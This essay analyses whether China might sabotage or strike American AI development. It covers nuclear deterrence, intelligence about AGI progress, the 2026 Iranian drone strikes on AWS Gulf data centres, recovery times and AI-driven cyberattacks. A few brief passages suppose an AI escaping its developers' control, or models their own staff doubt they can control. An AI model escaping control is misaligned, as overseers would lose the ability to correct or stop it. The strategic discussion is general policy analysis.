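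Chinese officials were already accusing the United States of preparing attacks on their country's infrastructure. On the day CNAS published the report, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that American agencies had positioned themselves in advance for possible large-scale destructive cyber operations (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). He was answering American allegations about Chinese hackers, and his remarks were not about AGI. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records a similar complaint from March. When reporters asked about Pentagon talks with AI companies on automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids, the spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

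### How the talk could feed Beijing's fears

Chinese specialists follow this American literature closely. A June digest from CISS (2026), a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, summarised a RAND paper by Philip Root, a former official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Root models the AGI race as a game with several stages. Both countries would gain most from cooperating, but mutual sabotage dominates, and each has a reason to damage the other's AI. He thinks they could escape this only if both understood that misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology would eventually ruin them both. A Chinese official could read the digest as a warning to cooperate, or as evidence that American strategists expect sabotage.

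Talk of strikes could matter most by changing what Beijing expects the United States to do with AGI. In the earlier example, with C at 200, China attacked if it thought the chance of the United States exploiting its lead was above about 56%. If Beijing puts that chance at 50%, waiting is worth 325 to it and attacking 300, so it waits. If American discussion of bombing Chinese data centres raises its estimate to 60%, waiting is worth only 280, and it attacks. The same news would not change the decision of a government far from the threshold. One report is unlikely to raise any government's estimate by ten points, but a series of reports, or a similar remark from a serving official, might.

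Talk of bombing China's data centres could give Beijing a pre-emptive motive as well as a preventive one. A government that expects such an attack may want to cripple the attacking forces first, even if it does not much fear American AGI. Supporters of MAIM would say that an open threat is better than a surprise, and that making a Chinese bid look futile might prevent one. But Stokes has not tied the threat to a clear line that Beijing could avoid crossing, and the exercise is partly meant to find out where that line would be.

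The US and China had opportunities to reassure each other. Yam News, citing Reuters, reported that they were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for mid-September, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. If China instead responded by dispersing and hiding its data centres, American agencies would find it harder to collect the intelligence that Stokes wants them to have before anyone decides on a strike.

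## Would Beijing see an American lead as a threat to its survival?

American talk of bombing data centres would alarm Chinese leaders far more if they already believed that an American AGI could end their rule or their country's independence. Whether AGI could do that depends on how far and how quickly it would shift military power. But Beijing would act on what it believed, so it might attack out of mistaken fear or ignore a real danger.

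Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the worst case, in which the United States uses AI-enabled dominance to undermine another country's survival. They doubt that AI would make this possible, but they expect the idea to worry foreign security officials more as AI improves, whether or not anyone can settle the technical question. A government that feared being trampled might decide to risk nuclear war, though it probably would not do so if it expected only to lose some markets and influence.

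### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect China

China's main protection against a stronger United States is its secure second strike, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He says wars between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger side. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let Washington dictate to Beijing on the issues Beijing cares about most.

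In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways a state could defeat a rival's second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived.

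Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might pick out their faint traces by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and underwater drones. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. China's submarines also generally stay near home, where its forces can guard them. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could still lose dozens of cities.

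Road-mobile missile launchers look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and that AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find launchers in them. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives AI developers pictures to train models on. Lalwani said the launchers' owners could respond with cheap measures, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys, and moving at night or under cloud.

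An attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily. Fearon expects that states could protect the most important links by disconnecting them from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. If an attacker did cut those links, it would still have to destroy the weapons before the links were restored.

All these operations would have to succeed together, without a rehearsal against the real target. If the United States had to destroy 100 launchers and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. The outcomes would not be independent, however, since one hidden software fault could cause dozens of strikes to fail. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of untested steps.

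### The case that AI could undo the deterrent

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that second strikes have been protected so far by the high cost of defeating them, which AI could greatly reduce. In the paper's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so missile defence is uneconomic. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would be cheaper than attack. Cheap hardware could also give the leading country a dense network of radar satellites to spot mobile launchers and submarine wakes, drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

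Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, but his example depends on a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could then make defense more expensive than attack again by adding cheap decoys.

Even the tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, where production takes between 31% and 51% of spending and the rest goes on research, development and administration. If AI did everything except production for free, total costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. To reach a tenth, production costs would have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths as well. Pimpale does expect production to become cheaper. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing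 can cost over $100,000, mostly for design and testing, although its parts may cost a few thousand. A country that AGI had made far richer could also win by outspending its rival.

The rival would meanwhile look for ways around the new defences. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon mentions a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces, and thinks a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes more conventional measures, with the United States, China and Russia already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

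Fearon has the stronger argument about whether a disarming strike would be reliable. No leader could be confident of finding every weapon, and a state with time to respond has many ways to hide or add more. But Beijing could fear a strike even when the risks were too high for Washington to attempt one. If the United States in the earlier example had a missile defence that stopped 90% of surviving missiles, and each launcher carried one missile, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 10%. An American president might well refuse to take a 10% chance of losing a city, but Chinese leaders would face a 90% chance that their deterrent would fail completely.

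Beijing would also have reason to think that Washington valued being able to destroy even some of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy points out that American policy has long been to threaten an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage they could do, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Most academic theorists consider this pointless and dangerous, because even a few surviving weapons could cause a catastrophe. In Fearon's auction, however, a country that expected to lose fewer cities might bid higher, and its rival would know this.

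Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrent to act before anyone has finished the satellites and interceptors. They would build more weapons, prepare to launch at the first warning and target the chip and AI industries behind the threat. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but that better first-strike weapons could make each side fear the other more in a crisis. Beijing could therefore feel much less safe than it does today even if its nuclear deterrent survived AGI.

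### Dangers that bypass nuclear weapons

A state can lose its independence without being defeated in a nuclear war, and its ruling party can lose power even in peacetime. The CNAS report lists five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI, and the political effects of the other four. China's missiles might do little to stop an AI-written campaign to turn its citizens against the Communist Party, or an American AI that had escaped its developers' control.

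Winter-Levy doubts that subtler pressure would work much better than force. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have little power to coerce it. Sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda have a poor record against nuclear states on issues that matter enough to those states. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could get huge majorities to agree on whatever the person controlling it wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead.

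Beijing may find that less comforting than Washington does. The Chinese Communist Party censors the press and the internet to prevent organised opposition, so it could regard division at home as a threat to its survival. Risking nuclear war over propaganda would be hard to justify, but cheap sabotage of the systems behind it would be easier.

### How fast power could shift

According to Lalwani and Winter-Levy, a "window of vulnerability" opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt, and it lasts until that state catches up. Something like this happened in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter, though the Navy could never have destroyed them all at once.

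Some American advantages would emerge faster than others. Thousands of satellites and interceptors would take years to build and launch, and China would see them going up. Better analysis of intelligence that the United States already collects could arrive with a software update. China might learn of such a breakthrough too late to move its launchers, or suspect a breakthrough that had never happened.

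The pace would also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is hard to measure even inside a company. In May, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised a risk report from Anthropic for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration. It also thought the report's survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR later published its own assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026.

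An intelligence explosion requires the pace of research to keep rising, so measuring the pace at one moment cannot show whether a sudden leap is coming. Suppose AI had doubled the pace. If it stayed there, two years would bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubled again every six months, the same two years would bring fifteen years' worth. The measured pace would be the same in both cases for the first six months.

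Other parts of research could hold the pace back. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case where each project still needs the same amount of work other than coding. If researchers had spent half their time coding, output could at most double, even if coding became instantaneous. This is Kwa's personal view, and some colleagues disagree with it.

AI research might also advance very fast for some time before it shifted the military balance enough to frighten a nuclear power. Fearon expects AI to keep making great advances on well-defined problems, such as chess and protein folding, but military dominance would depend on solving problems that are less well defined. Nobody can test a plan to destroy every Chinese submarine, and new weapons still have to be manufactured and troops trained to use them.

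Faster progress could still widen the gap in capability between the two countries. If Chinese companies stay six months behind while the pace doubles, that gap doubles too. They may be able to narrow it by learning from American models, as they do now, but a Chinese planner could not count on that.

### What Chinese policy aims at

Most public evidence about Chinese views of AGI concerns whether China wants to build it. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they treat AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve manufacturing, health care, science and government, and that they are competing in other areas, including cheaper models, wider adoption and robots. China's top models were several months or more behind America's. Alibaba planned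 to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Official statements fit this account. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, and state television told the country in its headline to "maintain an application-oriented approach". The American Enterprise Institute quotes the headline as evidence that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about AGI. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, the most influential Chinese view likens AI to electricity. On that view, being first matters less than using the technology well, and a rival's lead of a few months is no reason to panic.

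Other analysts think this picture is out of date. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, argues that the party now considers AGI both attainable and necessary. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies are supposed to turn the breakthroughs into products. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but a technology executive's ambitions are weak evidence of what the Politburo believes, since American executives said similar things for years before Washington took much notice.

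China might also be pursuing AGI in a different way. Many Chinese researchers doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and favour "embodied AI", which learns by acting in the physical world through robots, drones or cars. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) finds that China supports this approach both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, an earlier study by Hannas, Chang and Chou, reports that the country's top state-funded institutes are exploring alternatives to large language models. This complicates Chan's evidence, since the robots that Chan presents as an alternative to the AGI race could be part of it.

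The question is harder to settle because the Chinese term usually translated as AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. Local governments have used it for ordinary programmes that support computing power, data and applications. American readers who take every use of the term to mean AGI will therefore overestimate how often Chinese texts refer to it.

In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes interprets Chinese policy in four ways and concludes that the best description is a messy, still-developing mixture of them. That fits the evidence better than either of the confident accounts. China's ministries, local authorities and large private industry need not agree about what AI is for.

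### Whether Beijing fears what it does not seek

A government can fear a weapon it has no plan to build. China's emphasis on adoption could mean that its leaders think AGI is a fantasy, that they lack the chips for a race, or that they expect to copy whatever the Americans build. In each case, they would react very differently to an American breakthrough.

China's response to American chip controls is more direct evidence of how it reacts to pressure over AI. Chan says that the restrictions of 2022 and 2023, together with earlier ones on Huawei, shocked the party and the state. Beijing responded with an effort to make its own chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. So Chinese leaders can quickly become alarmed about technology and act on a large scale, though in this case they chose to build an industry rather than use force. But they had years to build it, and a government that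 thought it had only months might not consider a new chip industry an adequate response.

Chinese specialists also seem to draw little distinction between American companies and the American state. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. The Pentagon has since given them more reason to do so, with awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A commentary on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, presents a series of American policies going back to the Obama administration as a strategy for leadership in AGI, though most of those policies were about AI in general. If Chinese officials read them the same way, they could see a bid for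 AGI dominance long before Washington had decided to make one.

Fear of falling behind need not lead to hostility. An article published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, says that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but it also argues that the most serious risks cross borders and that Washington and Beijing should put AI safety on the agenda of their next high-level meeting. Someone worried mainly about American domination would probably have stressed something else, though an article written in English for foreign readers also serves a diplomatic purpose.

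Outsiders can be fairly confident about China's declared priorities, which as of spring 2026 were AI adoption, robots and self-sufficiency in chips. They can be moderately confident that these are real priorities, because much of the money has gone to them. They know very little about whether Xi Jinping and the few people around him privately consider an American AGI a mortal danger, and even less about what those leaders would think after a dramatic demonstration of one.

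In the earlier example of a war that would do China little harm, China attacked once it put the chance of a steep fall in its power above about 14%. A leader could believe that AI is probably like electricity, spend accordingly, and still see a one in seven chance that it is not. A five-year plan would not reveal that doubt. Public evidence can therefore make a desperate attack look unlikely, but it is a poor guide to whether Beijing would approve an attack that would do China little harm.

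### From belief to action

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a Texas National Security Review article, treats technological progress and beliefs about that progress as separate influences on the risks countries will take in bringing AI into the nuclear domain. The Two Moonshots scenario in the RAND exercises described by Predd and colleagues provides some evidence that beliefs drive decisions.

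RAND ran the scenario six times. Players met under a simulated national security adviser and had to recommend a course of action to the president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and that it wanted direct help from the government.

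The players all had the same reports but interpreted them differently. They debated whether the technical claims were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response and were more willing to consider options that might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

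The link between belief and aggression might run partly the other way, since players who already favoured toughness could have been quicker to see a decisive advantage. The term "aggressive" also covers ways of racing harder that players often recommended, such as more investment, easier energy rules and access to government data for AI companies. If Chinese leaders reacted similarly to an American bid, their first move would be to speed up their own programme. But the Americans in the game had a company that might already have won, whereas China would be behind, with fewer good chips, and might find that racing harder was not enough.

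The players were also not Chinese leaders, who would have a party to keep in power and a real war to fear. Michael Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that did have a Chinese team, though the scenario was not about AI. The American team took steps it thought would signal restraint, but the Chinese team saw them as preparations for combat. A similar misreading during an AI race would be hard to correct. Washington might slow a project down or move it to a better protected site to calm things, and Beijing could conclude that the Americans were close to building AGI and preparing to use it.

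## Could an attacker judge the moment, and would the attack work?

Chinese leaders could misread an American pause because most of what they can observe reveals little about how close anyone is to AGI. They might attack too early and start a war over an ordinary business, or attack too late for the damage to matter. Even a well-timed attack might delay the American programme by only a few months.

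### What an outsider can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, finds and measures them using satellite images, permits and company statements. *AI data centers* reports that the group's public tracker covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site listed at 1,000 megawatts therefore probably has between about 700 and 1,400. Chinese intelligence can presumably make better estimates, because it has its own satellites and spies.

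It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre can divide its capacity among many jobs and users, so the same building might be used to train a company's next model, answer customers' questions, or both.

Even perfect knowledge of a rival's hardware would be an uncertain guide to its AI capabilities, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data can achieve as much as more chips. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in an AI Frontiers essay on whether rivals can observe each other's AI. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had cost so much less to develop than leading American models. The episode shows that a government can watch a rival's chip supply closely and still misjudge what the rival can do with it, but it does not prove that a state could reach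 AGI unnoticed, since DeepSeek only narrowed the American lead.

Arnold also thinks progress may come in spurts too fast for spies to follow. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. No foreign government could notice such a change, agree on what it meant and respond in time.

An attacker would also have to watch many places. When Arnold wrote in August 2025, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models across many sites. He still thinks China can monitor American work more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese work, because security at American companies is lax and China's government faces few limits on how it hunts for foreign spies. The United States has one advantage, since Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to examine.

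Spying can also make a conflict more likely. A hacker who breaks into an AI company to measure its progress can also copy its secrets, and the victim may not know which the hacker intended. Arnold expects governments to respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information that makes their programmes look less advanced than they are. Their rivals' information would then be even less reliable.

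Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race would have these problems, not just one under MAIM. That may defend MAIM, but it doesn't show that an attacker could judge when to attack, and they themselves say that poor visibility could plausibly lead states to escalate early or through miscalculation. Inspections would help if both governments wanted reassurance, but a government secretly trying to win would have little reason to let inspectors in.

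### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anyone in Beijing can test a model once an American company releases it, but released models may be a poor guide to what the companies have. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubt that the strongest can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, foreign analysts would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

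The report also shows how much can leak. If dozens of people will talk to a journalist, a foreign intelligence service can probably learn a good deal too. But Chinese officials would still have to interpret what they heard. "Too powerful to release" could mean that a company was close to AGI, which would be a reason for China to act quickly. It could also mean that the company had built a useful but unreliable system and didn't know how to control it. In that case China might wait, since the company could be months away from putting the model to any strategic use, or it might act for fear that the model would escape.

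### Two ways to be wrong

A government that relies on uncertain intelligence can attack a project that posed no threat or fail to act against one that did. In Arnold's example of the first mistake, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and think it is dashing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. In his example of the second, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China gets superintelligence first.

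Reducing one kind of mistake usually means making more of the other. Suppose Chinese intelligence assesses 1,000 situations that look similar, and an American project is about to succeed in 50 of them. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the trade-off works.

| Standard of evidence | Real bids detected (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 | 95 | about 30% |
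| Strict | 20 | 10 | about 67% |

Most alarms under the loose standard are false, even though the agency detects four out of five real bids, because real bids are rare. In the earlier example of a prize worth 1,000, if China expected to lose 30 in a war, it attacked when it put the chance of a steep fall in its power above 14%. If it expected to lose 350, the threshold was 50%. An attacker that expected small losses would therefore act on the loose standard and be wrong about 70% of the time. One that expected heavy losses would have to wait for strict evidence, and would miss 30 of the 50 real bids.

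Low-level sabotage is therefore likely to come early, and often by mistake, while a major attack is more likely to come too late or not at all.

Arnold adds that each government may decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack. Either government could then attack without good evidence about the other's AI, as long as it believed the other was frightened.

### Why there is no clear trigger

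*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this difficulty "threshold observability". It questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

AI improves in many small steps, so officials who did nothing about the previous model will struggle to explain why the new one justifies a war. Even a sudden jump on one test would not show that war was justified, because nobody knows which combination of abilities would give a state a decisive strategic advantage.

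Waiting gives the attacker better evidence but less time to act. Suppose that over four months Chinese intelligence becomes 10%, 30%, 60% and then 90% sure that an American bid is real and close to success. Over the same months, the chance that an attack would still stop such a bid falls from 60% to 50%, 30% and 10%. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of stopping a real bid in the first month, 15% in the second, 18% in the third and 9% in the fourth. Even in the best month, China would have less than a one in five chance of succeeding, and it would only learn afterwards which month was best.

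An attacker could avoid some of this difficulty by acting many times on a small scale. If one act of sabotage turned out to be premature, China would lose a little money and perhaps some secret access, but it could try again when the evidence improved, which it could not do after a missile strike.

### What happened in the Gulf

Discussions of what a physical attack would do to a large cloud company were mostly speculative until March 2026. On 1 March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on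 one of the largest cloud providers.

The drones did lasting damage without flattening the buildings. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS described structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the company's warning that recovery would be "prolonged". More strikes followed, the last reported in early April, and AWS then expected repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

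That estimate was too optimistic. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says the company could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

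AWS's customers recovered much better than its data centers did. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that, according to AWS, most customers had been able to resume work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. Careem, a Dubai-based company, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

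The harm to customers depended largely on how far apart their copies were. Cloud companies divide each region into zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but the strikes damaged several zones at once. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that standard backup arrangements failed for this reason. AWS said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what services spread over several zones are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A customer with three copies in Bahrain might therefore lose everything, while one with copies in both Bahrain and Europe could carry on.

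The strikes are good evidence that a state can put a modern data centre out of action for at least half a year without destroying it completely. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would attack American AI. Iran was already at war with the United States and had far less to lose by escalating than China would in peacetime. The data centres were outside the United States, within easy reach of Iranian drones, and provided general cloud services to banks and other businesses. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, not because they feared AGI.

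Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College report in *Data Center Warfare* (2026), another article from the Modern War Institute, that an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month later, and that Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. They think data centres attract attack because they are large, expensive and immobile, and because damage to one harms every organisation that relies on it. But they add that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

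Governments may now find such attacks less shocking. Analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) say the United States attacked data centres in the Gulf region too. Kahn (2026) reports that Winter-Levy expects physical attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important, and not only in the Middle East. He may be right about wars that have started for other reasons, but starting a war in order to bomb a data centre is a much larger step.

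### How concentrated AI computing is

An attack on the American AI industry would have to disable much more than two regions of one company's cloud. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre had about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing, and that the three largest together had about 2,800 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

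The sites tracked by Epoch AI have a total capacity of about 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The three largest would have between a sixth and a fifth of that, counted the same way. Since Epoch's tracker covers a little under half of the world's AI computing, those three probably have somewhat less than a tenth of the world total. This is very concentrated compared with most industries, but losing three sites would not come close to ending American AI.

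The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI expects one site to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Vogt and Kollars warn that such "megacampuses" put enormous economic and military value in a handful of fixed places. But the number of large sites is also growing, and according to Epoch AI's data, leading American developers each use several. A single company could therefore lose its biggest site and still have a lot of computing power left.

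A bid for AGI might be spread across fewer sites than the AI industry as a whole. The largest training runs work best when the chips are close together, and a secret project would probably use as few sites as possible. An attacker that knew which site mattered could do far more damage than one that had to guess, so good intelligence would make an attack more effective as well as better timed.

Vogt and Kollars report that 67% of new American facilities are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Developers are therefore partly doing, for commercial reasons, what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended, which is to build away from cities. That distance would reduce the harm from a strike, but it might also make an attacker more willing to consider one.

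### What would survive a strike

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. If its owner keeps a copy far away, a strike on the data centre that trained it would not destroy the model. In the Gulf attacks, customers permanently lost access to data only where they had no usable copy elsewhere.

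Guarding against theft, however, could make a model easier to destroy. Each extra copy gives a thief another chance, so a company worried about Chinese spies might keep very few copies of its most advanced model. Keeping a copy offline at a distant site would solve much of this problem, and a government that took the danger of attack seriously would probably insist on it.

Most of the researchers would also survive, since they generally work in offices rather than data centres. Their know-how is spread among thousands of people at several competing companies, and many of these people have worked for more than one. They could continue their work on the remaining computers and might find ways to use them more efficiently, as DeepSeek did with limited hardware.

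The programme would lose computing power, and possibly some unfinished work. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals so that an ordinary breakdown won't force them to start again. After a strike, they could resume from the last saved copy if they had stored it elsewhere and could find enough chips.

A strike would slow AI research more during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research, than a similar strike would today. A company with 1,000 human researchers would still have all of them after losing half its computing, although they could run fewer experiments. A company that relies on 100,000 copies of an AI researcher could run only 50,000 after the same loss. But the United States would still have the AI, and could run it wherever enough chips remained.

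### Delay and prevention

An attacker can delay a rival's programme by destroying things that take time to replace. To stop it permanently, the attacker would have to keep destroying replacements, occupy the country, or persuade its government to give up.

How fast American companies build gives a rough idea of the delay. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a developer's total capacity grew at the same pace, even after an attack, it would recover from a loss in the times shown here.

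| Share of computing destroyed | Time to return to the previous level |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 month |
| 25% | about 3 months |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 75% | 14 months |
| 90% | about 23 months |

The delay could be shorter, because most AI computing is not devoted to one project. If a bid for AGI used 30% of the country's AI computing, the government could respond to an attack by ordering companies to hand over capacity that served ordinary customers. An attacker might then have to destroy more than 70% of the total before the project had to shrink.

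It could also be longer. The table assumes that building continues at full speed, but damaged suppliers, frightened investors and a shortage of chips would all slow construction. Tom's Hardware expected the chip shortage to hamper Amazon's repairs in the Gulf, and Tech Newsday reported that Pure Data Centre Group had paused its planned investments in the region. If the attacker also blocked the supply of advanced chips, the victim would have trouble replacing those it had lost.

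An attack might also strengthen the American effort. In peacetime, companies have to win over investors, local residents and regulators. After a Chinese strike, Congress might give them whatever they needed. A commercial race could become a wartime programme with more funding, better protection and much less concern for safety.

China would also have to expect damage to its own AI programme. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and more difficulty getting new ones, so if the two countries destroyed equal shares of each other's computing, China could take longer to recover.

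The victim can prepare by spreading out its computing. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urge governments to prioritise geographic dispersal and not to rely on cybersecurity alone. The UAE has considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The size and heat of the largest AI sites would make that difficult. Dispersal is more practical, but a single training run may be slower if its chips are far apart.

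### How AI is changing cyberattacks

AI is making cyberattacks easier to attempt. Models can now do much of the skilled work of finding weaknesses in software and using them to break into networks, which could help either side.

A model that can break into a test network may still fail in a real attack. A simulated network may have nobody defending it, whereas an AI company could notice unusual activity and shut the intruder out. Even a successful break-in might not set back the company's research for months, since a company with good backups may recover quickly.

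Even so, AI helps the attacker. It can search many systems at once, work without rest and easily repeat a failed attempt. A government no longer needs a team of rare experts for every operation, so it could have more operations ready when its leaders wanted them. Criminals and smaller states could also afford to carry out such attacks. An American company might then have more trouble working out who had attacked it, and Washington might wrongly blame China.

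A defender can use the same models to test its own network before anyone attacks, and fix the flaws it finds. It has full knowledge of how the system works and permission to look everywhere. If each search is cheap, a company can repeat it after every change. American AI companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than anything China can buy, which should give them a considerable advantage.

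Defenders may be slow to use AI to protect themselves. An AI can find in an afternoon a weakness that takes a company weeks to repair without disrupting its business, and an attacker needs only one that the defenders have missed. Using the strongest models for defence also means giving them access to sensitive systems, and a company has good reason to hesitate if its own staff doubt that they can control those models.

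The balance may therefore shift with each new model, favouring attackers at first and then defenders once companies have used the model to repair their systems. China would be most tempted to act while American systems still had many weaknesses that AI had only recently made easy to find. A Chinese planner who expected those weaknesses to be fixed soon might use secret access before losing it, even if the evidence of an American bid was still poor.

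### What each kind of attack could achieve

China could probably carry out the milder forms of attack now, but those that would do lasting damage would risk a major war.

| Kind of attack | Is it feasible? | What it would probably achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing models or methods | Yes, while security is weak | A smaller American lead, with the American programme intact |
| Covert sabotage | Probably, though any one operation may fail | A delay of weeks or months, until defences improve |
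| Open cyberattack | Uncertain, and depends on whose AI is ahead | Disruption for days or months, and probably reprisals |
| Strike on American-owned data centres abroad | Yes, where they are within reach | Little delay to American AI, and a serious crisis |
| Strike on a few sites in the United States | Possible, but extremely dangerous | A delay of months, and probably war |
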